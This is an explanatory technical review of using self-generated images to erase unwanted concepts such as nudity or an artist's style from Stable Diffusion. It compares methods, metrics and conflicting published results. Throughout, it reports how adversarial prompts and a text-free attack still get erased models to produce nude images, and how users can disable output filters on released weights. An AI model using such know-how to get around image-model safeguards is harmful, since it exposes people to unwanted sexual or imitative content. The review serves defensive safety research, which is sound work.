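# Self-generated images as training and guidance signals in image-model safety

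## What are self-generated images, and what are they used for in image-model safety?

A self-generated image is one that developers sample from a model and then use to train or guide that same model. In image-model safety, researchers use such images mainly to stop a text-to-image model from producing unwanted content, such as nudity or the style of a living painter. The model generates images of that content, and a training or sampling procedure uses them to define what to remove. Generating the images takes little compute. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed about three minutes on one consumer graphics card for a set of 200, and no outside dataset. It is harder to determine whether the images define the unwanted content well, and the answer depends on how the models work.

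### From noise to image

Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. Version 1.4, from 2022, is still a main test model in papers from late 2026. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the generator's three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can turn a latent back into an image. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. A denoising network uses those vectors to generate a new latent.

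To train that network, developers take the latent z of a training image, choose a noise level t and mix in random noise ε:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The coefficients α_t and σ_t set how much of the picture and how much noise the mixture contains. The network receives the noisy latent z_t and the caption c, and outputs a prediction of the added noise, written ε(z_t, c). Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the true noise. The prediction also gives an estimate of the finished picture, because subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives the implied clean latent, (z_t − σ_t ε(z_t, c)) / α_t.

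To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes part of the predicted noise and repeats, often for 50 steps. The decoder then turns the final latent into an image. A different random start gives a different image for the same prompt, so one prompt can produce hundreds of reference images, which a training method uses as examples of a concept.

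One further step matters for nearly everything in this field. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by randomly blanking the condition during training. At sampling time the network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

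$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt, and the guidance scale ω multiplies it. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At ω = 1 the result is 0.3, and at ω = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, it is 0.95. Stronger guidance makes the image follow the prompt more closely, but Ho and Salimans found that it also makes the samples less varied.

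If the sign in front of the bracket is negative, the same arithmetic pushes the picture away from the condition. This is called negative guidance, and safety researchers use it both during sampling and as a training target.

### Why erase a concept at all

Concept erasure means changing a trained image model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, called the target concept. If the target is a painter's style, prompts that name the painter should no longer produce pictures that resemble the painter's work, and all other prompts should work as before. Some methods fine-tune part of the network, and others calculate new weights directly from a formula. Kim and Qi also count interventions during sampling as concept erasure, although these do not change the weights.

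Developers have two more obvious safeguards, but neither is complete. The first is to filter the training data, as the makers of Stable Diffusion did for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 risky prompts through version 1.4 and the filtered version 2.0. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

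That comparison involves two models that differ in more than their data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment, training the same model repeatedly on datasets that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images. Nine tenths of their test prompts were adversarial, meaning written or optimised to make a model produce what it should not. The share of unsafe outputs was 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, and 16.6% when none were. Removing every image that any of four classifiers had flagged lowered it only to 13.6%. The training images in these runs came from other image generators; a run on real web images with no flagged content gave 23.1%. On harmless prompts, the share stayed near 1% for every model. Filtering therefore reduces unsafe outputs, but determined users can still elicit them. It also can't fix a problem discovered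 after training unless the model is trained again.

The other safeguard is to check outputs. The first Stable Diffusion release came with a filter that censored unsafe pictures, but users could switch it off because the code was public. A company can keep such a filter in place if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it publishes the weights. Erasure is most clearly useful for published models, because the change is part of the model that users download.

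In practice, developers combine these measures. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company filters training data, fine-tunes its FLUX image models several times to suppress certain concepts, and supplies filters for deployment. In an outside firm's test with nearly 4,000 prompts, the fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The test did not cover retraining the published model to restore a suppressed concept. Gandikota and colleagues originally argued that a model with concepts erased from its weights would be safe to distribute because nobody could get around the change, but later attacks have made that claim hard to defend.

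### Three uses

The most direct use of self-generated images is as examples of what a model should avoid generating. To erase the concept of churches from Stable Diffusion, Li and colleagues used the unmodified model to generate 200 images from the prompt "a photo of church". They then fine-tuned the model to move its noise predictions away from both the images and the word. This extends ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a method by Gandikota and colleagues that uses only the word.

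Images of content to keep protect the rest of the model during erasure. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) erases nudity using 109 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture shows a nude person, and the other shows the same person in the same pose and scene with clothes painted in by an image-editing model. Training redirects the nude picture towards the clothed one. The clothed picture is also an example of content to preserve, so whenever the model in training is given a noisy version of it, its prediction has to match that of a frozen copy of the original model. These images are not strictly self-generated, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 did the editing and version 1.4 was the model being trained. Much of each picture outside the clothes is also unchanged from the source image.

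Some methods steer sampling away from unwanted images without any training. For its artist-removal experiments, *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses pairs of images generated from the prompts "a landscape painting, Van Gogh style" and "a landscape painting, oil painting". Both images have the same subject, so they differ mostly in style. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, use a set of unwanted images instead of pairs. At the early sampling steps, they measure how close the unfinished picture is to each image in the set, average those images with more weight on the closer ones, and push the picture away from that average. In one demonstration, they asked Stable Diffusion for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings. It imitated Munch's *The Scream*, which was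 not in the prompt, and their method removed the imitation while keeping Barbie.

The unwanted images in that demonstration were four real paintings, all versions of *The Scream*, but the procedure would have run just as well on four imitations generated by Stable Diffusion.

### The concept in the world and the concept in the model

Someone therefore has to choose which of two distributions the reference images come from. The world distribution, p_world(x | c), is the range of images x that show the concept c in the world. Photographs are drawn from this distribution, which for a parachute includes every photograph of one, weighted by how often each kind occurs. The model distribution, p_model(x | c), is the range of images the model produces when someone asks it for the concept, and self-generated images are drawn from it.

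What a model draws can differ greatly from what the prompt describes. When Li and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of parachute", it hardly ever drew one. They had to add phrases such as "in the sky" or "flying" to get usable pictures. A method that assumed the plain prompt produced parachutes would have learned to avoid whatever the model drew instead.

Li and colleagues prefer, on principle, to draw reference images from the model distribution. Because the aim is to remove something from the model, they want images that show what the model produces, and a photograph of a kind it never produces is little use as a guide to what needs suppressing. This is reasonable, but they overlook that a model can also show a concept when it isn't asked for it. In their own examples, the word "rhodesian" led Stable Diffusion to generate exposed buttocks, and "birth" had a similar effect,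 although neither word means anything like nudity. Pictures sampled from "a photo of nudity" need not include what those words bring up. Guidance narrows the sample further, since at the usual scale the model produces more typical versions of a concept and fewer unusual ones.

The result is also judged by standards that don't depend on the model. A painter who objects to imitation is thinking of real paintings, and a nudity detector applies the same categories whichever model made the picture. Reference images can closely match what the model usually produces and still have poor coverage, meaning that they contain only a small share of the concept's real variety. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice, and the three measures they rely on need some care.

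### How researchers score an erased model

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts, often adversarial ones, that still make an erased model produce the target concept, so lower is better. It depends on the attack as well as the model. Xiang and colleagues tried seven attacks on a copy of Stable Diffusion from which ESD had erased Van Gogh's style. One succeeded 0% of the time, another 32%, and one that uses no text prompt 60%. A low ASR shows that the tested attacks mostly failed, but a different attack might still succeed.

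The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how the images are judged. Kim and colleagues tested ESD on nudity with 79 prompts from the Ring-A-Bell benchmark and got an ASR of 45.6% using the nudity detector NudeNet. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) also tested ESD with 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, but used a vision-language model to sort the images into four classes and found full violations in 13.9%. Different random seeds or copies of the erased model may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Li and colleagues also define ASR differently, as the success rate of the plain prompts plus that of the attack. Because judges and definitions vary, scores from different papers should not be ranked together.

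ASR does not measure whether the model still produces sensible images. A detector that looks only for nudity passes a picture of meaningless texture as safe, so Kil and colleagues gave their judge a class for irrelevant images. RECE, an erasure method that calculates new weights by formula, had no full violations on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, but 45.6% of its images were irrelevant to the prompt. The judge agreed with human raters in 82.6% of cases across eight kinds of harm, and in 93% for sexual content. Kil and colleagues introduced the scheme alongside their own erasure method, which does well on it, but the deterioration under RECE is real enough, since it produced twelve times as many irrelevant images as the unmodified model.

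To see what erasure does to ordinary pictures, researchers generate images from harmless captions, usually from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares such a set with a reference set. A pretrained vision network converts every image into a list of features, and each set is then summarised by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

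$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give zero. The reference set is usually real photographs, but not always. For ESD with nudity erased, Kim and colleagues report an FID of 27.38 against real COCO photographs, on which the unmodified model already scores 25.04. Kil and colleagues report 4.91 against the unmodified model's own images, so their figure measures how far erasure has moved the model's output from the original. FID does not describe any single image, and Kim and colleagues warn that viewers may not notice small improvements in it.

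The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. The CLIP model places images and texts in a shared space, and the score is the similarity between their positions, so a higher score means a closer match. The score does not measure realism or variety, and it can barely change even when the images change considerably. In tests by Kil and colleagues, the erasure method UCE scored 0.269 and the unmodified model scored 0.268, but UCE's images differed more from the original model's, as measured by FID, than those of the other three methods that change the model's weights.

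FID and CLIP scores computed on everyday captions do not show how erasure affects concepts close to the target. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticises most existing benchmarks for stressing the strength of erasure and hardly testing whether similar but distinct concepts survive. Erasure can damage these concepts considerably. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by changing the layers that do not read the prompt, features of his style also disappeared from images in other artists' styles.

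## How is a model trained to avoid a concept using images it has made itself?

Most methods that erase a concept with generated images extend ESD and reuse its training target. Gandikota and colleagues derived this target by specifying which images a model should produce after the concept is erased.

### The ESD objective

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model generates the image x, and P(c | x) the probability that x shows the concept c. The erased model should follow the distribution

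$$P_{\text{erased}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The more clearly an image shows the concept, the less likely it becomes, and the exponent η sets the strength of this effect. For example, the original model might generate two images equally often, one showing a church with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.01. At η = 1, the model with churches erased should generate the first image 90 times less often than the second.

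Stable Diffusion has no component that calculates P(c | x), but Bayes' rule rewrites it in terms of distributions that the model does represent:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(x)}$$

Substituting this, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla \log P_{\text{erased}}(x) = \nabla \log P(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P(x)]$$

P(c) and the normalising constant disappear because neither depends on x. Each remaining gradient is a score, the direction in which an image has to change to become more probable. At noise level t, a diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of the score multiplied by −σ_t. Every term contains this factor, so it cancels, and the result is a target for the noise prediction:

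$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

This uses negative guidance as a training target. If the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the target at η = 1 is 0.1. The last step of the derivation is approximate because adding noise to the erased distribution does not give exactly the same result as combining the noisy distributions.

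Training uses two copies of the denoising network, one frozen and one trainable. In each of 1,000 updates, the trainable copy starts to generate an image of the concept and stops partway. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this unfinished image once with the concept's name and once without it, and the two predictions are combined into a target. The update moves the trainable copy's prediction for the concept's name towards this target.

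ESD already trains on images the model generates itself, although these are only partly denoised and are not collected into a dataset. They determine where in the denoising process the correction applies, but its direction comes only from the word that names the concept.

The derivation covers every image the model could produce, but training corrects only the predictions for one word. How training affects other prompts depends on which weights change. For artists' styles, Gandikota and colleagues change only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network. For nudity, they change the other layers, because the model can produce nudity even when the prompt does not mention it. *To Generate or Not* (2023), which introduced one of the field's standard attacks, reports that 76.05% of 142 prompts still produced nudity when it attacked their method, ESD.

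### Co-Erasing

Li and colleagues presented Co-Erasing, their extension of ESD, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They argue that ESD fails because a word describes a visual concept poorly. As evidence, they collected nude images that models still produced after erasure and used CLIP to measure how similar these were to the word "nudity" and to images generated from "a photo of nudity". The collected images were much more similar to the generated images than to the word. However, CLIP similarity tends to be higher between two images than between an image and any text, so the comparison favours images. Including unrelated images would have made it more informative.

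The method begins with the 200 images generated from the prompt "a photo of nudity", after a classifier has discarded poor ones. Each training step uses one of them, chosen at random. CLIP's image encoder converts the image into an embedding, and a small pretrained network turns the embedding into four vectors, each the same length as the 77 vectors that represent a text prompt. This network comes from IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets Stable Diffusion accept an image as a prompt.

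Both sets of vectors enter the denoising network through cross-attention. The layer computes queries Q from the latent, and keys K and values V from the prompt. It then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here d is the length of the key vectors. Co-Erasing runs this operation separately for the text and the image and adds the two results. The training target is the same as in ESD, except that the condition c now consists of both the word and the image. The image branch is not needed after training, so the finished model has the same architecture as the original and takes only text. The images affect it only through the weights they helped change.

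Images contain more than the target concept. A picture of a church may also show trees, so training could suppress trees as well. Li and colleagues try to prevent this with text-guided refinement, another attention operation in which the image supplies the queries and the word supplies the keys and values. Attention returns a weighted average of the values, so under the published formula the refined signal is a mixture of the word's vectors, and the image only sets the proportions. It is therefore unclear how much visual information remains after refinement.

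Li and colleagues tested these components separately on nudity, and also trained ESD with longer lists of words such as "erotic" and "obscene". The attack success rate (ASR) they report includes prompts that already succeed without an attack.

| Training signal | ASR before attack (%) | ASR under attack (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 20.42 | 76.05 | 17.29 | 0.302 |
| Four words | 11.02 | 58.47 | 17.22 | 0.304 |
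| Seven words | 4.23 | 38.13 | 17.52 | 0.298 |
| Ten words | 3.39 | 29.66 | 17.83 | 0.296 |
| One word and images | 4.30 | 32.60 | 22.98 | 0.301 |
| Refined images, no word | 4.24 | 27.12 | 24.56 | 0.302 |
| One word and refined images | 0.85 | 16.96 | 18.77 | 0.302 |

Training on unrefined self-generated images cuts the attack success rate by more than half but makes ordinary pictures clearly worse. Refining the images first cuts the rate by nearly half again and restores most of the lost quality.

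Ten words alone do better than one word with unrefined images on every measure except the CLIP score, and they need no image encoder. Adding the last three words still lowered the ASR by 8.5 points, and going from one word to ten raised FID by only 0.54. These figures hardly support Li and colleagues' argument that adding words soon stops helping and harms image quality. One word with refined images resists the attack better than ten words alone. Li and colleagues did not combine refined images with ten words, so it is unclear whether images would still help much if the text described the concept well.

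Adding prompts does not always help. *Beyond Text Prompts*, which introduces a rival method called TICoE, reports that giving ESD a bank of prompts about guns left the attack success rate against it at 20%.

The first row of the table is also a problem, because Li and colleagues seem to have copied this one-word result from *To Generate or Not* and measured the rest themselves. Its percentages correspond to 29 and 108 of 142 prompts, and the 76.05% matches that paper's figure exactly. Most of the other rows fit a set of 118 prompts, of which 0.85% is one and 29.66% is 35. The detector settings probably differ too. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) follows the protocol of *To Generate or Not* and counts any NudeNet score above 0.45 as nudity, whereas Li and colleagues required 0.75, which finds less nudity in the same images.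 The fall from 76.05% to 32.60% may therefore overstate what the images contributed, and the comparison between ten words and refined images is more reliable.

For other concepts, refinement mainly protects image quality. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style using text and images, the ASR under attack was 2% with and without refinement, but refinement lowered FID from 27.19 to 17.40. For the tench, a freshwater fish, FID fell from 29.45 to 18.34 while the ASR rose from 0% to 4%, or two prompts out of 50. Refinement lowered both ASR and FID for churches and parachutes.

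### Adding images of what to produce instead

Co-Erasing trains a model to move away from nudity without specifying what should replace it. Chen, Wang and Li (2025), in *Bi-Erasing*, argue that this leaves hollow or incoherent regions in the pictures. They add a second set of images that show safe alternatives, and give each set its own training target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}^{\text{neg}} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{neg}} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

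$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}^{\text{pos}} = \epsilon_{\text{pos}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

The predictions on the right-hand side come from a frozen copy of the model, with ε_neg conditioned on an unsafe image, ε_pos on a safe one, and ε_∅ on neither. The negative target is the same as in ESD. The positive target strengthens whatever the safe image shows, as ordinary guidance does for a prompt. Training starts with the negative target and gradually gives more weight to the positive one.

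Bi-Erasing also masks the images before encoding them. It uses a segmentation model to find the relevant region and replaces everything else with the picture's average colour. For nudity, Chen and colleagues prompt the segmentation model with "woman" and "man", so the mask removes the room around a person but keeps the face and hair, which have nothing to do with nudity.

In a preliminary test by Chen and colleagues, adding safe images as a second target weakened the erasure. The test used prompts such as "naked person", with no attack. The unmodified model produced nudity in 91% of images, a version with only the negative target in 48%, and a version with both targets in 57%. The second target improved FID slightly, from 15.87 to 15.48.

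The main ablation by Chen and colleagues looks more favorable to the method. ASR was 48% with text alone, 32% with text and both sets of images, and 18% with text and masked images. FID stayed between 18.18 and 18.92. They always added the safe and unsafe images together, so the drop from 48% to 32% could come entirely from the unsafe ones. The masks are the only new component that this ablation tests separately.

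### Conflicting results for Co-Erasing

Chen and colleagues also tested Co-Erasing, and their results for nudity are far worse than the original ones. *Beyond Text Prompts* contains another test:

| Source of the figures | Stable Diffusion version | NudeNet threshold | ESD, before / under attack (%) | Co-Erasing, before / under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.75 | 20.42 / 76.05 | 0.85 / 16.96 |
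| Chen and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.5 | 20.42 / 76.05 | 17.46 / 70.65 |
| *Beyond Text Prompts* | 1.5 | 0.6 | 37 / 71 | 18 / 56 |

The figures for ESD and four other erasure methods are identical in the first two rows. Chen and colleagues write that they evaluated every method with its official configuration, but independent runs would not agree to two decimal places. Their FID and CLIP scores for the same five methods also match those in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which used version 1.4. The table in *Bi-Erasing* therefore seems to combine new measurements for Co-Erasing and Bi-Erasing on version 1.5 with older ones for the other methods on version 1.4. Bi-Erasing scores 15.25% before the attack and 62.71% under it, not far below the apparently copied figures for ESD.

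The change of base model is unlikely to be the main cause, because two papers found only small differences between versions 1.4 and 1.5, and version 1.5 was safer in both. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training* made a text encoder safer in version 1.4 and then moved it to version 1.5, where the ASR under attack fell from 21.13% to 16.20%. When *Beyond Text Prompts* applied TICoE to guns, the rate was 10% on version 1.4 and 2% on version 1.5.

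The detector is a more likely cause. Both later tests used a lower threshold than Li and colleagues and counted more body parts. Chen and colleagues included male breasts, and *Beyond Text Prompts* included feet, armpits and bellies. These choices greatly affect the count. On the same 4,703 prompts, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave 646 detections in *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), with a threshold of 0.6, but 189 in the test by Li and colleagues. *TEA* (2026) also shows pictures of clothed people that NudeNet counted as nude because a shoulder or midriff was visible. When Xiang and colleagues tested ESD under attack, they got an attack success rate of 76.1% with NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 and 5.6% with a judge based on a vision-language model.

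If Li and colleagues did copy the ESD result from a test with a threshold of 0.45, their table compares ESD under a lenient detector with Co-Erasing under a strict one, which would make the advantage of images look larger than it is. The results for objects fit this explanation. Li and colleagues and *Beyond Text Prompts* both used CLIP to recognise objects, and the benefit of images largely held up. For churches, Co-Erasing's ASR under attack was 6% in the original test and 12% in the later one, where ESD scored 76%.

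The detector does not fully explain the difference in results, however. On the 4,703 prompts, Li and colleagues counted 80 exposed body parts for ESD and 13 for Co-Erasing, while Chen and colleagues counted 130 and 104. If each group used the same detector for both methods, Co-Erasing's images removed 84% of the detections left after ESD in Li and colleagues' test and 20% in Chen and colleagues' test. Chen and colleagues may have trained a weaker version of Co-Erasing. Another table in Li and colleagues' paper also gives different counts, 43 for ESD and 4 for Co-Erasing. Nobody has published results for the same Co-Erasing model at both detector thresholds, which would show how much the detector matters.

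For now, *Beyond Text Prompts* has the fairest comparison for nudity, because it appears to test both methods on the same base model with the same detector. Using images lowered the ASR from 37% to 18% before the attack and from 71% to 56% under attack. This is an improvement, but the model is still not safe, since it fails on more than half of the attacked prompts. The test may also be somewhat unfavourable to Co-Erasing, because its purpose was to show that TICoE works better.

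### Can images replace the text?

Results also differ for training without text. Li and colleagues found that unrefined images alone lowered the ASR for nudity to 5.08% before the attack. Chen and colleagues found that images alone lowered it from the unmodified model's 91% to 90%, or to 86% with masks.

The test prompts differ, since Chen and colleagues asked for nudity explicitly and many of the prompts in the other test do not. But the remaining measurements suggest that the training also had very different effects. After image-only training, Chen and colleagues' model followed prompts for nudity almost as closely as the original did, with a CLIP score of 29.24 against 29.31 (on a scale 100 times larger than the one above). This is probably because their training corrects the predictions the network makes when it receives an image as a prompt. Users supply text, so the correction affects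 their results only if it carries over through shared weights. Including the word in training makes the correction apply to text directly.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the correction did carry over, but it also affected ordinary pictures. For the five concepts they tested, using unrefined images without text gave an FID 7 to 14 points higher than using text alone. Image-only training seems to have worked there because it changed the model broadly.

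### Training on pairs of images

Co-Erasing and Bi-Erasing use a reference image as a prompt, whereas VisualErase (Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) has the network denoise the image. VisualErase trains on pairs of images, adding noise to a picture of the target concept and training the network to recover a different picture without the concept.

For nudity, Xiang and colleagues use the 109 pairs of nude and clothed pictures. For Van Gogh's style, they start from 100 images and make ten realistic versions of each. For Taylor Swift, they replace the face in 50 images. They do not say whether the original pictures are generated or real. They also tried a commercial image generator from OpenAI for the celebrity pairs. It refused to edit the face, and when they gave it only a description of the scene, it changed the pose and the background. Such a pair would train the model to change the whole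 scene as well as the face.

The training target follows from the formula for the implied clean latent. Let z_src be the latent of the original picture and z_ref that of the edited one. The noisy input is z_t = α_t z_src + σ_t ε. Requiring the implied clean latent to equal z_ref and solving for the noise prediction gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z_{\text{src}} - z_{\text{ref}})$$

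Where the two latents agree, the target is the true noise, as in ordinary training. Where they differ, the extra term moves the result towards the edited picture. This target specifies the result and requires no frozen model to calculate, whereas ESD's target only gives a direction away from the concept.

Xiang and colleagues apply the target twice, once with the picture's caption as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. With the empty prompt, the noisy picture is the only input that contains the concept, so the network has to change how it handles the picture. In tests on Van Gogh's style, the attack that uses no text prompt succeeded in 66% of cases after training with captions only, in 2% after training with the empty prompt only, and in none after training with both. Training with both raised FID from the unmodified model's 14.0 to 22.0, but matching the frozen model on the edited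 pictures brought it down to 14.7.

For nudity, the attack without text succeeded in 39.0% of cases against ESD and in none against VisualErase, according to the judge that Xiang and colleagues built. With NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45, the rates were 86.4% and 19.5%. Under the attack from *To Generate or Not*, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases for VisualErase and the judge flagged none. NudeNet's false alarms included male torsos, armour and puppets. On 83 labelled images, the judge raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity. At that rate it would be very unlikely to miss 36 genuine cases, so most of those 36 NudeNet detections were probably wrong.

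The training pairs for VisualErase have a clothed picture as the target, but the trained model sometimes replaces nudity with a blurred patch that looks like censorship rather than clothes. Xiang and colleagues compared VisualErase with eight other methods on nudity, but not with Co-Erasing or Bi-Erasing, so it remains unknown whether edited pairs work better than images generated from a simple prompt.

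## Do generated images represent a concept better than real photographs for erasure?

Only one published experiment seems to have directly compared generated images with photographs for erasure, and the generated images worked clearly better. Li and colleagues used Co-Erasing to erase nudity, once with images from Stable Diffusion and once with photographs. Attacks succeeded half as often against the model trained on generated images. Li and colleagues expected this because, in their view, self-generated images "exactly represent the model's knowledge" of a concept. However, that reasoning holds only under certain conditions, and the two sets of images probably differed in more than their source.

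### What a mismatch costs

The case for self-generated images is that each one marks a place where the model puts probability and needs correcting, while a correction to something it never draws changes nothing that users see. To make this precise, let q be the distribution of the reference images. Let ℓ(x) be the erased model's remaining error on an image x, meaning the squared gap between its noise prediction and the ESD target, averaged over noise levels. Training minimises the average of this error over q:

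$$L_q = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\ell(x)], \qquad \ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}(z_t, c) \rVert^2$$

Users, however, experience the average over p, the distribution of images that the original model tends to produce. If q includes every kind of image that p does, reweighting connects the two:

$$L_p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x)\right] \le M\,L_q, \qquad M = \max_x \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

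When q equals p, M is 1 and the training error equals the error that matters. If the reference images lack a kind of picture that the model makes, M is infinite, and a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on that kind of picture.

Suppose a model asked for churches draws exteriors 90% of the time and interiors 10%. A collection of photographs contains 45% exteriors, 45% interiors and 10% aerial views, which the model never draws. M is then 0.90/0.45 = 2, so the error on the model's own pictures could be up to twice the training error. Out of 1,000 updates on the photographs, 450 go to exteriors, compared with 900 for self-generated images, and 100 go to aerial views. This is a real disadvantage, but longer training could make up for it.

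A photograph also can't give the network a wrong target under this loss. A frozen copy of the model can calculate the target for any noisy image, so an irrelevant photograph at worst wastes an update. A network that matched the target everywhere would have zero error whatever the reference images were. The source of the images matters because training is short and the network has to generalise from the ones it gets. The source should matter less at high noise levels, where photographs and generated images look almost the same.

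The weakest part of the argument is the choice of p. Not all users type the prompt that produced the reference images, and an attacker looks for whichever prompt works best. Suppose an adversarial prompt makes the church model draw only interiors. The ratio for interiors is then 1/0.10 = 10 with self-generated images and 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 with photographs, so the photographs give the better guarantee against this attack. Something similar could happen with nudity. Li and colleagues generated their images from "a photo of nudity", but their example test prompts include requests for oil paintings, digital art and a statue.

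ESD matches the model's distribution even more closely than a fixed set of generated images does. Gandikota and colleagues sample the partly denoised images from the copy being trained, so q changes along with the model. This may make the erased model more vulnerable to attack. Once the model stops generating churches for the word "church", its samples contain few churches and training has little to correct, even if an unusual prompt could still produce them. Photographs, or a fixed set of images from the original model, would keep providing examples of churches throughout training.

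### Images as input and images as a condition

The matching argument applies most directly when the network takes the reference image as input, as in TICoE, the method from *Beyond Text Prompts*. TICoE encodes a generated picture, adds noise at a random level and has the network predict the noise. The training target has the same form as ESD's, and the text condition is a random blend of prompts that a language model wrote. The reference images therefore determine where the correction applies, as q does in the formula.

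Even with TICoE, the inputs do not exactly match those of ordinary sampling, because the method first passes the noisy latent through a small transformer at three sizes and adds half of the result back to the latent. The paper calls its generated images "unbiased visual priors" but includes no test with photographs. Its ablation for guns suggests that the text matters a great deal. The attack success rate was 2% for the full method, 16% without the multi-scale step and 38% without the blended prompts.

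Co-Erasing instead uses the reference image as part of the condition, so the image changes the target and not the noisy latent. A reference image is useful here if it shifts the noise prediction in the same direction as harmful prompts do, even if the model would not have generated that image. An irrelevant photograph can do more harm than in TICoE because it steers the correction in the wrong direction.

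Generated images may still have an advantage as conditions. An image generated from the word "nudity" probably has an embedding that fits the word well, so the correction may carry over more easily to text prompts. Researchers could check this without training anything. Kil and colleagues already decide when to intervene during sampling by calculating the cosine similarity between the shifts that a user's prompt and a harmful concept cause in the noise prediction. Replacing the concept's keywords with a reference image in this calculation would show whether photographs or generated images cause shifts more similar to those from harmful prompts.

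### The direct comparison

Li and colleagues took their photographs from a dataset of sexual images scraped from the web. The first two rows below show their results for "real" and "generated" images. The third row comes from their separate test of refinement, the step that uses the word to pick out the relevant part of an image.

| Images used with the word "nudity" | ASR before attack (%) | ASR under attack (%) | FID | CLIP score |
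|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 14.40 | 33.90 | 23.89 | 0.305 |
| Generated, refined | 0.85 | 16.96 | 18.77 | 0.302 |
| Generated, unrefined | 4.30 | 32.60 | 22.98 | 0.301 |

The refined generated images did better than the photographs on every measure except the CLIP score. If the test had 118 prompts, as most of the paper's nudity figures suggest, attacks succeeded on 40 prompts after training with photographs and on 20 after training with generated images. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 6 to 28 percentage points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it.

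However, refinement might explain the difference. Li and colleagues do not say whether they also refined the photographs, and the results for photographs look much more like those for unrefined generated images than those for refined ones. Between photographs and unrefined images, the rates under attack differ by 1.3 points, or one or two prompts, and the FIDs differ by 0.9.

The published formula for refinement also supports this, because under it a refined photograph and a refined generated picture would both be mixtures of the word's own vectors. It is hard to see why such similar signals would leave 17 prompts producing nudity before the attack in one case and only 1 in the other. Either the photographs were used unrefined, or the code does not follow the formula.

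If the photographs were unrefined, they should be compared with the unrefined generated images in the third row, which have almost no advantage under attack. The model trained on those generated images still failed less often on plain prompts than the model trained on photographs (4.30% against 14.40%), but the attack raised its failure rate by more (28.3 points against 19.5).

The paper reports one result per source, with no repeated runs or error bars. A few configurations appear in two of its tables with different figures, which roughly indicates the noise. For parachutes, the full method has an attack success rate of 6% and an FID of 18.65 in one table, and 8% and 17.03 in another. For tench, the method's FID is 16.06 in one table and 18.34 in the other. An FID difference of 0.9 could therefore easily be noise, while the gap of 5.1 between photographs and refined images is probably real.

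Li and colleagues may also have selected the generated images more carefully than the photographs. They filtered the generated images with a classifier but mention no such filter for the photographs. They describe this classifier as one that the attacks already require, so it may be the same one that judges whether an attack has succeeded.

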